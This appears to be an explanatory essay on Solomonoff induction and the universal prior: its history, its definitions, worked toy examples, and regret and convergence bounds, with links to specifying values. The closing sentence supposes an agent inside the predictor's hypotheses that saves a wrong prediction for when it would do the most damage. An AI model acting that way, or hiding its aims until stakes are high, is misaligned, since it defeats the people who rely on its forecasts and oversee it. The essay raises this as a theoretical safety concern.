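# Solomonoff induction and the simplicity prior: an ideal of learning and its limits for specifying values

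## What problem does Solomonoff induction address?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical model of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff set out in the early 1960s. It considers every explanation of the data that a computer program can express, and gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Programs that conflict with the data lose their weight, and the prediction is a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for judging practical methods and as a simple case for studying the effects of preferring short explanations.

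Most people expect the sequence 01010101 to continue with a 0, because they assume the rule is "alternate 0 and 1 forever". But "alternate for eight symbols, then write only 1s" fits just as well and puts a 1 next. So does "repeat the block 010101011". Infinitely many rules fit, since adding any continuation to the eight symbols gives another one. Less contrived rules can also disagree. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, gives the sequence 010011000. The runs may grow by one each time (one of each symbol, two of each, three of each), which makes the next symbol a 1, or they may double from one to two to four, which makes it a 0.

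The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume had already described the general problem. Every inference from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic cannot prove this, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and experience cannot prove it without assuming it. In the 1940s and 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which past patterns we should extend, a question that remains even if we set Hume's problem aside. "Regularities are where you can find them, and you can find them anywhere," Goodman wrote. Solomonoff's theory addresses Goodman's question far more than Hume's, because it gives a way to rank patterns but doesn't prove that nature has any.

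### Keep every explanation, or prefer the simplest

One old answer is to keep every explanation that fits the evidence. In his *Letter to Pythocles*, Epicurus tells a student of the heavens that anyone who rejects one explanation while keeping others that fit the phenomena equally well has left the study of nature for myth. At the start of the letter, he exempts some propositions of physics that allow only one explanation, such as that everything consists of bodies and intangible nature. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, retell a follower's example of a dead body seen from far off. Poison, disease and attack all remain possible causes of death until someone goes over and looks.

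Giving equal belief to every explanation that fits the evidence fails as a complete method, as Rathmanner and Hutter show with the example of a wristwatch. When the watch shows one o'clock, it may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has put the watch forward as a joke. If all of these deserve equal belief, nobody can use a watch to tell the time.

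The other old answer is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. It handles the watch example, but it leaves two questions open. The first is what counts as simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes the number and conciseness of a theory's principles from the number of kinds of thing it posits, and a theory can be simple in one sense and complex in the other. The second is why simpler explanations should be true more often. Sterkenburg points out that the razor is nearly trivial if it only recommends convenient theories. If it is meant to lead to true ones, it seems to need the assumption that the world itself is simple.

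The two answers can be combined by keeping every explanation that fits, as Epicurus advised, but giving the simpler ones more weight. The statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys suggested something similar for equations in 1921, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Weighting every explanation equally also fails arithmetically if the list is infinite, because probabilities must add up to one and infinitely many equal shares cannot. However the weight is distributed, almost all of the explanations must get very little.

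### Bayes' rule and evidence in bits

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine starting weights with data, and it needs a few terms. A hypothesis is a claim definite enough to assign probabilities to data, such as "the symbols alternate, starting with 0". Its prior is the probability it has before the data arrive: one in a thousand, say. Its likelihood is the probability that the data would have if it were true. For 01010101 that is 1 under the alternating hypothesis and 1/256 under the hypothesis of a fair coin. The posterior odds are the odds between two hypotheses once the data are in, and the rule for them is a multiplication:

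posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood of one hypothesis ÷ likelihood of the other)

Suppose someone's initial odds of alternation versus the coin are 1 to 1,000. After eight alternating symbols, the odds are 256 to 1,000, or roughly 1 to 4. Two more bring them to 1,024 to 1,000, making alternation slightly more likely than the coin.

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and we can then measure evidence in bits. A hypothesis gains one bit on a rival when it makes the data twice as probable as the rival does. Each alternating symbol has probability 1 under alternation and 1/2 under the coin, so it gives alternation one bit. The prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against alternation amount to just under ten bits, so ten symbols overcome them.

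We can also score a forecaster in bits. Under the logarithmic loss used in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a forecaster loses one bit for giving probability 1/2 to what happened, two bits for giving it 1/4, and nothing for giving it probability 1. The losses over a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. So the difference between two forecasters' total losses equals the evidence, in bits, for the one with the smaller loss.

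The rules "alternate forever" and "alternate for eight symbols, then write only 1s" both give 01010101 probability 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the data provide zero bits of evidence between the rules, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The ninth symbol will separate these two rules, but the same problem will then arise with a rule that switches after nine. Under Bayes' rule, Goodman's puzzle becomes entirely a question of which prior to choose.

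What Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view holds that there is no general answer to where the prior should come from. On this view, rationality requires that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another and that new evidence change them by Bayes' rule, while the starting point is an assumption that suits some circumstances and fails in others. Solomonoff's supporters think one can do better. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, credits Solomonoff with a partial solution, a single "universal" prior that can stand in for any computable one and yield almost the same predictions. It is still disputed whether this prior is free of assumptions or is itself one very broad assumption.

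### Programs as a common language for hypotheses

Putting a prior on every explanation requires a list of explanations, and computer science provides one. A sequence is computable if some fixed mechanical procedure produces it. The digits of π are computable because a short procedure can generate as many of them as needed. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing made "mechanical procedure" precise with an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. Its head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions determines each step. A universal Turing machine can read the description of any other Turing machine and do what that machine would do. A laptop is an example, apart from its limited memory, because it runs a chess program or a tax program depending on which one its owner loads.

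A universal machine can run every computable hypothesis as a string of 0s and 1s, and these strings can be listed. There are uncountably many infinite sequences, far more than there are programs, so most sequences have no program. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that computable processes, with a source of randomness where the physics is random, cover essentially everything found in science. Sterkenburg considers the restriction to computable hypotheses a very general assumption about nature that is hard to assess.

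Programs also give a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a chosen universal machine U print x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a string of one thousand 9s. The string is long, but the phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" describes it completely, and so does a one-line program. A thousand digits drawn at random have no such short description. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short, but it fits an enormous number of strings, so it doesn't identify any one of them. A program that prints the random string has to contain the digits themselves, which take up about 3,300 bits.

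Few strings have a program much shorter than themselves, so finding such a program for some data reveals something unusual about the data. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs of n − 10 bits or fewer. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

Complexity can also be measured relative to information one already has. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as an extra input. A long novel has a high K, but its conditional complexity given a copy of itself is only a few bits, because the program just has to copy its input.

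The measure applies to rules as well as strings. "Alternate forever" needs only a short loop. "Alternate for 8,192,417 symbols, then write only 1s" needs the loop, an instruction to switch, and the number, which takes 23 bits to write. A prior that halves with each extra bit gives the second rule a probability millions of times smaller than the first, but not zero.

Measuring simplicity by program length largely settles what Occam's razor means by "simple", although the choice of universal machine can change each complexity by up to a constant. It does less to explain why we should prefer simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg argues that attempts to justify the razor with Solomonoff's theory fail, because a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which patterns to expect. That seems right, and it matters wherever the correct program might not be a short one.

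### From Carnap to Levin

Solomonoff induction grew out of a project in philosophy. Rudolf Carnap, who taught at the University of Chicago, wanted an inductive logic, a rule that would determine how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis from the form of the statements alone. Carnap saw that the obvious starting point, treating all possible sequences as equally probable, makes it impossible to learn from data. For example, if each of the 256 sequences of eight binary symbols has probability 1/256, the next symbol is always equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever symbols came before it.

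In 1950 Carnap proposed instead to treat each possible count of 1s as equally probable and to divide that probability equally among the orderings with that count. With eight symbols there are nine counts, and 70 orderings contain exactly four 1s, so 01010101 gets 1/9 × 1/70, or 1/630. After many 1s, this method makes another 1 more probable. The probability is given by a formula already known from Laplace, which adds one to the number of 1s so far and divides by the number of symbols so far plus two. But the method learns only frequencies, so on an alternating sequence it never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, even after a million symbols. Over the first eight symbols it does worse than the fair coin.

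Carnap regarded these systems as first steps, for very simple languages. The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought the project could not succeed. He argued in 1963 that an adequate method should eventually detect any computable pattern, and that no computable method can do that.

Solomonoff, who had studied physics at Chicago and attended Carnap's courses, was at Dartmouth College in 1956 for the summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) records an exchange there between him and John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem came down to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered as a counterexample the problem of predicting how a sequence continues, given its start. McCarthy replied that if a machine had produced the start and kept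 running, its further output would surely be a reasonable continuation. The conversation stopped there. It contains most of the idea of Solomonoff induction, but not a way to choose among the many machines that produce the same start.

Solomonoff published his answer in a technical report in 1960 and then in a two-part paper. The abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) describes priors that depend on the lengths of the inputs a universal Turing machine needs to print a sequence. It also states that the paper contains few rigorous results.

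The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same measure of complexity and published it in 1965. He was interested in what it could mean to call a single finite string random. Gregory Chaitin, in the United States, was a third inventor. Kolmogorov cited Solomonoff's priority from 1968, but by then the measure was already known by Kolmogorov's name. Gács and Vitányi suggest that hardly anyone had paid attention to Solomonoff's 1964 papers before Kolmogorov cited them. Around 1970, Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin gave the universal prior a sound mathematical basis. Levin had found Solomonoff's informal presentation hard to digest, and he built the framework mainly to study complexity and randomness. Later theorems about prediction rely on it.

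### Value specification

Value specification is the task of giving a machine the goals its designers want it to have, by rules or by examples. Rules are the direct way, but they tend to miss cases. An instruction to keep a patient free of pain, taken literally, permits permanent sedation. People recognise at once that this is wrong, but they are much better at judging cases than at writing down in advance the principles behind their judgements, which makes examples attractive.

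Learning from examples can be treated as a prediction problem. Rathmanner and Hutter show how to convert any task of sorting items into classes. The sequence lists each example item followed by its class, then ends with a new item, whose class is the next symbol to predict. If the items are situations and the classes are people's verdicts on them, a good enough predictor will supply the verdict on a situation that nobody has judged yet, without having to state a theory of human values. Since one can ask it about any case, having the predictor is practically as good as having the function from situations to verdicts.

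A theory of ideal prediction might therefore help. Designers who use a narrower method must guess beforehand what form human values take, and a wrong guess rules out the right answer from the start. Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis. If some program reproduces the verdicts people would give, it starts with a weight above zero, and enough examples might give it the most weight.

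But a list of verdicts is finite, just as 01010101 is. One program may track what people care about, and a shorter one may track what the judges happened to notice or found polite to say. If both match every verdict, the list gives no evidence for one over the other, and the shorter program remains more probable because its prior is higher.

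## How does the universal prior turn program length into probability?

The standard definition of the universal prior chooses the bits of a program by coin flips and counts only the flips that the machine reads, so a program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ. Counting only these flips keeps the total weight finite. If every string of n bits counted as a program with weight 2⁻ⁿ, the weights of the 2ⁿ strings at each length would add up to 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite.

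### Programs written by coin flips

The definition uses a monotone machine, a kind of Turing machine that reads its input tape and writes its output tape from left to right. It can't go back on either tape, so it never erases a printed symbol. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) adds that the machine pauses if it needs an input bit that hasn't arrived. More input can therefore extend the output but never change what is already there. This suits prediction because a record of observations grows in the same way.

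Suppose a fair coin decides every input bit. The chance that the input starts with a particular n-bit string is 2⁻ⁿ, because all n flips have to match it. The prior penalizes longer programs because each extra bit halves this chance.

A toy machine shows how it works. It responds to three codes and prints nothing on any other input:

- 00: copy all further input bits to the output
- 010: print 0 forever
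- 01100: print 010101... forever

The output can begin with 01 in two ways. The flips may give 0001, which is the copying code followed by 01, or 01100. These have probabilities 1/16 and 1/32, so the chance that the output begins with 01 is 3/32.

The universal prior is the same calculation for a universal monotone machine. M(x) is the probability that the machine, fed with coin flips, prints an output that begins with x:

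M(x) = sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p for x

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) define a minimal program for x as an input that the machine has read in full, and no further, when it writes the last symbol of x. In the toy example, 01100 is a minimal program for 01, but 011001 is not, because the machine never reads its last bit.

The output may continue after x, and these continuations make prediction possible. Given the data x, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Solomonoff induction consists of repeating this division as each new symbol arrives.

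### Why no program may begin another

If the sum included both 01100 and 011001, it would count every sequence of coin flips that begins with 011001 twice. Including only minimal programs prevents this, because no minimal program for x is the beginning of another. A set of strings with this property is called prefix-free. A sequence of flips can begin with at most one string in such a set, so the strings' probabilities can't add up to more than one.

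This fact is known as Kraft's inequality, and it can be pictured on a line from 0 to 1. The program 0 takes the left half of the line, 10 takes the next quarter, and 110 and 111 take an eighth each. The line is now full, so any further program would have to begin with one of these four. Short programs take up a lot of the line, so a prefix-free set can contain only a few of them.

Every code has to mark where it ends, which takes extra bits. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes one way to do this. The code starts with a row of 1s and a 0. The number of 1s is the number of bits in the binary number that comes next, and that binary number is the length of the description that follows it. A description of 1,000 bits needs ten 1s, a 0 and a ten-bit number in front of it, for a total of 1,021 bits. The overhead grows only with the logarithm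 of the description's length. From here on, K also counts only programs that mark their own end in this or a similar way.

### Probability that goes missing

On the toy machine, M(0) is 9/32 and M(1) is 4/32, which add up to 13/32. The other 19/32 is the probability of inputs that start with an unused code, on which the machine prints nothing.

Universal machines lose probability too, because some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing more. So in general M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x), whereas a true probability measure requires equality. A function that satisfies this weaker condition and assigns the empty string a value of at most 1 is called a semimeasure.

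Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that some probability goes missing after every string. For a string of n symbols, the missing share is at least c × 2^(−K(n)), for some constant c above zero. This is because any program that prints the string, and perhaps more, can be made to stop after n symbols by adding an instruction at the front. This lengthens the program only by the instruction and a description of n, so the programs that stop always hold at least that fraction of the weight.

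Removing the programs that stop producing output would be neater, but no algorithm can identify them all. Sterkenburg treats semimeasures mainly as a technical necessity, because no program can list all the computable probability measures and nothing else. A program can list all the monotone machines, but the list includes those that stop producing output. Lang interprets the missing probability as the chance that the sequence, or the universe, ends. Sterkenburg finds such readings strained, since one could encode an ending in the sequence itself.

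Forecasters who want probabilities that add up to one can rescale them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give Solomonoff's method, which divides the weight of each possible next symbol by the total weight of them all. On the toy machine, the first symbol is then 0 with probability 9/13 and 1 with probability 4/13. Rescaling doesn't change the odds between the symbols, but it makes the prior somewhat harder to approximate.

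### A weighted average of hypotheses

Each input to the toy machine has two parts: a code that picks a rule, and any further bits that the rule uses. A universal machine's input has the same form. It starts with a code for some monotone machine T, and the rest serves as T's input. Wood and colleagues use this to split up the sum. The flips spell out T's code, of length ℓ(T), with probability 2^(−ℓ(T)). The remaining flips are then random input for T, whose output begins with x with some probability P_T(x). Adding up over all machines gives

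M(x) = sum over T of 2^(−ℓ(T)) × P_T(x)

This is a Bayesian mixture. Each machine is a hypothesis, 2^(−ℓ(T)) is its prior, and P_T(x) is its likelihood on the data x.

The hypotheses in the mixture are the lower semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that some program can produce rising estimates that approach the right value, though we may never know how close they are. P_T is an example, because one can run T on all inputs in parallel and add the weight of each new minimal program for x to a running total. Levin showed that, conversely, every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine (leaving aside the value for the empty string). The mixture therefore includes every computable way of assigning probabilities to sequences, including Carnap's 1950 rule, which learns frequencies but never learns that a sequence alternates.

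Many texts start from the mixture instead and choose the weights directly:

ξ(x) = sum over i of 2^(−K(i)) × νᵢ(x)

Here νᵢ is the i-th semimeasure in a computable list, and K(i) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number i. Levin showed around 1970 that M and ξ differ by at most a fixed factor, however long x is. A factor of 1,000, for example, changes the total loss over the whole sequence by only about ten bits. M and ξ can still give different predictions for a particular next symbol.

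Wood and colleagues found that the two recipes agree more closely and define the same family of priors, again leaving aside the empty string. Every universal machine's prior M exactly equals the mixture for some choice of list and weights, and every mixture with positive, lower semicomputable weights is exactly the prior of some universal machine.

The coin can be biased. If it lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35, while an equally long program of ten 0s has a probability of one in ten billion. Yet Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, proved that such a coin yields the same family of priors as a fair one, taken over all suitable universal machines. The same holds for any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability.

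So halving the weight with every bit is only one way to write these priors, which is a good reason not to treat the formula as a proof of Occam's razor. But for a fixed machine and a fair coin, a longer code contributes less weight to its hypothesis.

### How evidence repays the length penalty

Each of the toy machine's three codes stands for a hypothesis. The 2-bit code copies random input, which represents a fair coin. The 3-bit code represents all zeros, and the 5-bit code represents alternation. Their starting weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The table shows each weight multiplied by the likelihood as the sequence 01010101 comes in. The last column gives the probability that the next symbol continues the alternation, after the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

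| Data so far | Fair coin | All zeros | Alternating | Next symbol continues the alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 9/13 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/32 | 2/3 |
| 010 | 1/32 | 0 | 1/32 | 3/4 |
| 0101 | 1/64 | 0 | 1/32 | 5/6 |
| 01010101 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1/32 | 65/66 |

The all-zeros hypothesis starts with four times the weight of alternation, but the second symbol rules it out. No sequence can rule out the coin, but its weight halves with every symbol, while the weight of alternation stays the same. The odds of coin to alternation are 2 to 1 after 01, 1 to 1 after 010, 1 to 2 after 0101, and 1 to 32 after 01010101. Alternation then has 32/33 of the remaining weight and predicts a 0 with certainty, while the coin has 1/33 and gives a 0 a probability of 1/2. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is therefore 32/33 + 1/66, or 65/66.

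Alternation started three bits behind the coin and gained one bit on it with each symbol. Counting input bits gives the same result. To print n symbols, the machine needs n + 2 bits with the coin (the 2-bit code plus n flips that happen to match the data), but only 5 bits with alternation, however large n is.

Suppose the machine has a fourth code, of 12 bits, for the rule "alternate for eight symbols, then print only 1s". This rule prints the same first eight symbols as plain alternation, so after eight symbols its weight is still 1/4,096, which is 1/128 of the weight of plain alternation.

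A 1 as the ninth symbol rules out alternation and leaves the coin twice as probable as the switching rule. If the tenth symbol is also a 1, the two are equally probable. If the eleventh is too, the switching rule is twice as probable as the coin.

### Noise

Real data seldom follow a rule exactly. Suppose a string of 1,000 alternating symbols has 125 errors scattered at random. A program that prints this exact string has to specify where the errors are, which takes about 540 bits for nearly all such strings. The prior need not penalise the noisy rule itself by these 540 bits.

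A hypothesis can assign probabilities to symbols instead of naming each one, so its length penalty need not grow with the data. Consider a program that reads three random bits before each symbol and prints the wrong symbol if all three are 1. Each symbol is then wrong with probability 1/8. If the code for this rule takes 20 bits, it adds 20 bits to the length penalty, whether the data contain a thousand symbols or a million.

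The errors affect only the likelihood. The noisy rule gives each wrong symbol probability 1/8 and each right one 7/8, so it gives these data a total probability of about 2⁻⁵⁴⁴. A fair coin gives them 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The noisy rule gains 456 bits of evidence over the coin, which outweighs its initial disadvantage of 18 bits. The first error rules out strict alternation. Even someone who knew the rule and the error rate, but not where the errors would fall, would have a log loss of about 544 bits on these data.

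Troiani and Murfet describe two kinds of program in the sum for M. Deterministic programs fix the output completely. Samplers first read their rule and then use further input as random bits, as the noisy rule does.

A sampler can also handle an unknown error rate by using its first flips to pick one. Troiani and Murfet built a general machine of this kind for families of distributions with adjustable parameters, provided every outcome always has at least some minimum probability. The machine narrows down the parameters in ever finer steps as it prints. The probability it gives to any data stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the usual Bayesian average over parameter values.

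In well-behaved cases, not knowing the parameters adds ½ log₂ n bits for each parameter, plus a constant, where n is the number of observations. One unknown error rate thus adds about five bits over 1,000 symbols, plus the constant.

### Many long programs against the shortest one

The three-flip program also shows why M adds up the weights of all the programs instead of using only the shortest. Each input that makes it print the noisy data is 3,020 bits long, with 20 bits for the rule and three for each symbol. Each such input has weight 2⁻³⁰²⁰, but seven of the eight possible triples produce a correct symbol. Since the data has 875 correct symbols, there are 7⁸⁷⁵ of these inputs, and their total weight is about 2⁻⁵⁶⁴.

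A cleverer program could compress the errors and reach nearly the same weight by itself. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) studied how far this holds in general by comparing M(x) with 2^(−Km(x)), where Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Measured in bits, the gap between them is at most about twice the logarithm of Km(x), but it can exceed any fixed number of bits. Even a small gap can spoil predictions, because they depend on ratios between neighbouring values.

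Hutter constructs a machine on which the shortest program is a poor guide. Scaled down to ten bits, the machine has 1,024 programs of that length. One prints 0 forever. Another 1,022 each print a different number of zeros, from none to 1,021, and then print 1s. The last program starts an ordinary universal machine, whose contribution we can ignore.

Suppose 500 zeros have appeared. The shortest program that continues with a 0 and the shortest that continues with a 1 both have ten bits, and this tie lasts until 1,022 zeros have appeared. But after 500 zeros, 523 of the ten-bit programs still agree with the data, and only one of them prints a 1 next, so M gives a 1 a probability of about 1/523. With 64-bit programs, a predictor that used only the shortest program could make more than 10¹⁹ errors on a sequence of all zeros.

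Predicting from only the shortest program for each possible next symbol fails in a different way on noisy data. Program lengths are whole numbers, so the ratio between the two programs' weights is always a power of two. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the more probable symbol can only have probability 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on. If a coin lands on heads 70% of the time, these predictions can never settle on 0.7. M's predictions can, because M adds up the weights of infinitely many programs.

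The ordinary K(x) is even worse for prediction because it is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. That program must specify where x ends, which has nothing to do with what comes next. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, shows that, up to a constant, K(x) exceeds −log M(x) by at most the complexity of the length of x.

Lang applies the idea of total weight to hypotheses. The usual account gives a hypothesis the weight 2^(−K), which depends on a single shortest description. Lang instead gives it the probability that a sequence of random coin flips begins with any of its codes. Every hypothesis has infinitely many codes, because a universal machine can run a second universal machine that runs the program, but some hypotheses have many more codes of a given length than others.

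Suppose one hypothesis has a single code of 20 bits, another has 2,048 codes of 30 bits, and all their other codes are too long to matter. The first has weight 2⁻²⁰ and the second has weight 2¹¹ × 2⁻³⁰, or 2⁻¹⁹, so the second is twice as probable even though its shortest code is ten bits longer. Lang suggests that this could happen when a description involves many choices that make no difference, such as the choice of coordinates in a description of the universe.

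For single finite strings, this can't happen on a large scale. By the coding theorem, if the programs that print a string x and then halt have a large total weight, at least one of them must be short, up to a constant. The proof runs all programs in parallel and assigns x shorter and shorter codes as more programs for it turn up. Doing the same for hypotheses would require checking whether two programs give equal probabilities to infinitely many strings, which no algorithm can do in general. Lang concludes, without proof, that the theorem probably fails for hypotheses.

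With Lang's alternative weights, the mixture equals M exactly, not just up to a factor. The weights 2^(−K), however, can be approximated from below, and changing the machine that defines K alters them by at most a constant factor. Lang expects the alternative weights to lack the first property and argues that they lack the second.

Both sets of weights lead to the same M, up to a constant factor, so the choice matters less for predicting the next symbol than for judging how probable a hypothesis is. When a designer wants a machine to learn one function and a simpler one fits the examples equally well, the natural way to compare their priors is by the lengths of their shortest programs. If the intended function needs ten more bits, its prior is 1,024 times lower by this estimate. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two functions have similar numbers of equivalent programs. If the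 intended function had 1,024 programs at the longer length and the simpler function had only one program, their priors would be equal.

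## What do the theorems guarantee, and what do they leave open?

The theorems about Solomonoff induction limit how much more it can lose in total than a rival predictor or someone who knows the true probabilities. They all rest on dominance, the property that the mixture gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any of its members gives it.

### From dominance to a bound on regret

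Every term in the mixture ξ(x) = sum of wᵢ × νᵢ(x) is zero or more. Dropping all the terms except one can only lower the sum, so for every member νᵢ and every string x

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ × νᵢ(x)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns these probabilities into total log losses:

loss of ξ on x ≤ loss of νᵢ on x + log(1/wᵢ)

The difference between the two losses is the regret. Since wᵢ is 2^(−K(i)), the regret is at most K(i) bits, the length of the shortest description of the rival. This bound holds for every sequence, however long, with no assumption about its source. The same bound holds for M with a constant added, because M and ξ differ by at most a fixed factor.

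The noisy alternating rule with the 20-bit code loses about 544 bits on 1,000 symbols with 125 errors, so a mixture that gives it a weight of 2⁻²⁰ loses at most 564 bits. Over a million symbols, the mixture still loses at most 20 bits more than the rule, or 0.00002 bits per symbol.

If a fixed rule of 1,000 bits generates the sequence, the rule predicts every symbol with no loss, and the mixture's total log loss is at most 1,000 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, even in an infinite sequence. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) point out in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that this bound cannot be improved much for binary data, because each symbol can reveal only one bit about the rule.

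Other weights would not do much better. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that a different computable weighting can reduce the penalty for a hypothesis by at most about the length of the program that computes the weighting. For instance, someone could give a favourite 1,000-bit hypothesis a weight of 1/2, but the program for those weights would have to contain the 1,000 bits.

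### Convergence to the true probabilities

Suppose now that the data come from a random source μ whose probabilities some program can compute. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M's predictions approach the source's own probabilities. For binary data, the theorem limits the expected total of the squared differences between them:

expected sum of (M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))² ≤ ½ × K(μ) × ln 2 ≈ 0.35 × K(μ)

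K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities, and ln 2, about 0.693, converts bits to natural logarithms. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the theorem with the same constant. (The constant for switching between M and ξ is left out here and below.)

The theorem follows from the regret bound. The source is itself a member of the mixture, so the regret relative to it is at most K(μ) bits. A forecast that differs from the true probability by d loses, on average, at least 2d²/ln 2 bits more than the true forecast does. For d = 0.1 that is 0.0289 bits. (If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.6, the exact figure is 0.031.)

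A source of 1,000 bits therefore allows an expected total squared error of at most 347. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such predictions is at most 347/0.01, or about 34,700. For errors above 0.01, the limit is a hundred times higher, about 3.5 million. These limits apply to the whole infinite sequence. On average, at least 96.5% of the first million predictions would be within 0.1 of the true probability.

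The error on an unlucky sequence can exceed these averages, but seldom by much. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, measure error by the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. By this measure, the expected total error for a 1,000-bit source is at most 693, and the chance that the total exceeds 714 is less than 1 in 22,000.

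Good probabilities also lead to good decisions. Hutter considers a predictor that chooses an action at each step and incurs a loss between 0 and 1, depending on what happens next. The square root of its expected total loss is at most √(2 × K(μ) × ln 2) higher than the square root for someone who knows the source. This bound is 37.2 when K(μ) is 1,000 bits. If the informed person's expected total loss is 10,000, the predictor's is at most about 18,800. If it is a million, the predictor's is at most about 1,076,000, which is less than 8% more.

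### Two meanings of "universal"

Sterkenburg separates two senses in which a predictor could be universal. It could be reliable, meaning that its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever the source is computable, or optimal, meaning that it does nearly as well as any rival on any data. People have called Solomonoff induction the ideal of learning for both reasons.

The convergence guarantee is attractive because it assumes so little about the source of the data. Statisticians often assume that observations are independent or that the source does not change over time. The guarantee requires neither assumption, so the future may differ from the past, provided that some hypothesis on the list describes how. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the guarantee for agents that learn alongside other learning agents, where both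 assumptions fail.

That condition still requires that a program can describe the world. The statistician Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The condition can also fail for a less exotic reason. M is not computable, so a world that contains a Solomonoff predictor and reacts to its predictions may not be computable either. Meulemans and colleagues enlarge the list of hypotheses to deal with such cases.

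The optimality guarantee limits which predictors M is compared with, but assumes nothing about the data. Suppose the shortest description of a weather service's forecasting software is ten million bits long. Then M's total loss will never exceed the software's by more than about ten million bits, whatever the weather does. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, and tried to show that it will succeed if any method does.

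The guarantee for M is somewhat weaker than Reichenbach's slogan. It concerns total log loss, and a rival's predictions may converge on some sequence where M's do not. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal predictors of this kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge with each other. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor can be universal in either sense, so a forecaster could not use M.

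Neither guarantee depends on a preference for simplicity, because the proofs require only that every weight be above zero. If a 20-bit hypothesis and a 1,000-bit hypothesis exchanged weights, the mixture would still dominate both, and only the constants would change. This is one reason Sterkenburg doubts that the theory can justify Occam's razor. The weights do determine which sources the predictor learns quickly, which matters a great deal when data is limited.

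### Errors can come late

A limit on total error does not limit the error at any particular time. For simple problems, such as estimating the bias of a coin, the error after n observations is typically about 1/√n. Chernov and colleagues explain that no similar rate is available for M because its list of hypotheses is too broad.

One example is a sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever. After the zeros, M gives the first 1 a probability of at most about 2^(−K(l)), up to a constant factor. For a typical l of around a trillion, that is less than about one in a trillion. M therefore predicts almost perfectly for a trillion steps, then incurs a log loss of about 40 bits or more on the first 1. The regret bound allows this, because any program for the sequence must encode l and is therefore at least about 40 bits long.

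The probability that M gives to a change doesn't fall smoothly as the run of zeros grows. A change after exactly 10¹² zeros has a much shorter description than a change after a typical number of similar size, so M gives it more probability. For a fixed computable sequence, Rathmanner and Hutter show that the probability of a wrong symbol at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps, but the exceptions can include the step that matters most.

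Total error is a poor guide when some errors are much worse than others. Hutter's decision bound assigns the worst possible mistake a loss of 1. For a 1,000-bit source that someone with full knowledge could predict with zero loss, the bound on the predictor's total loss is 1,386. The bound therefore allows 1,386 worst-case mistakes, and it doesn't guarantee that they happen early, while the stakes are low. If one of the hypotheses contained an agent, that agent could in principle save a wrong prediction for when it would do the most damage.

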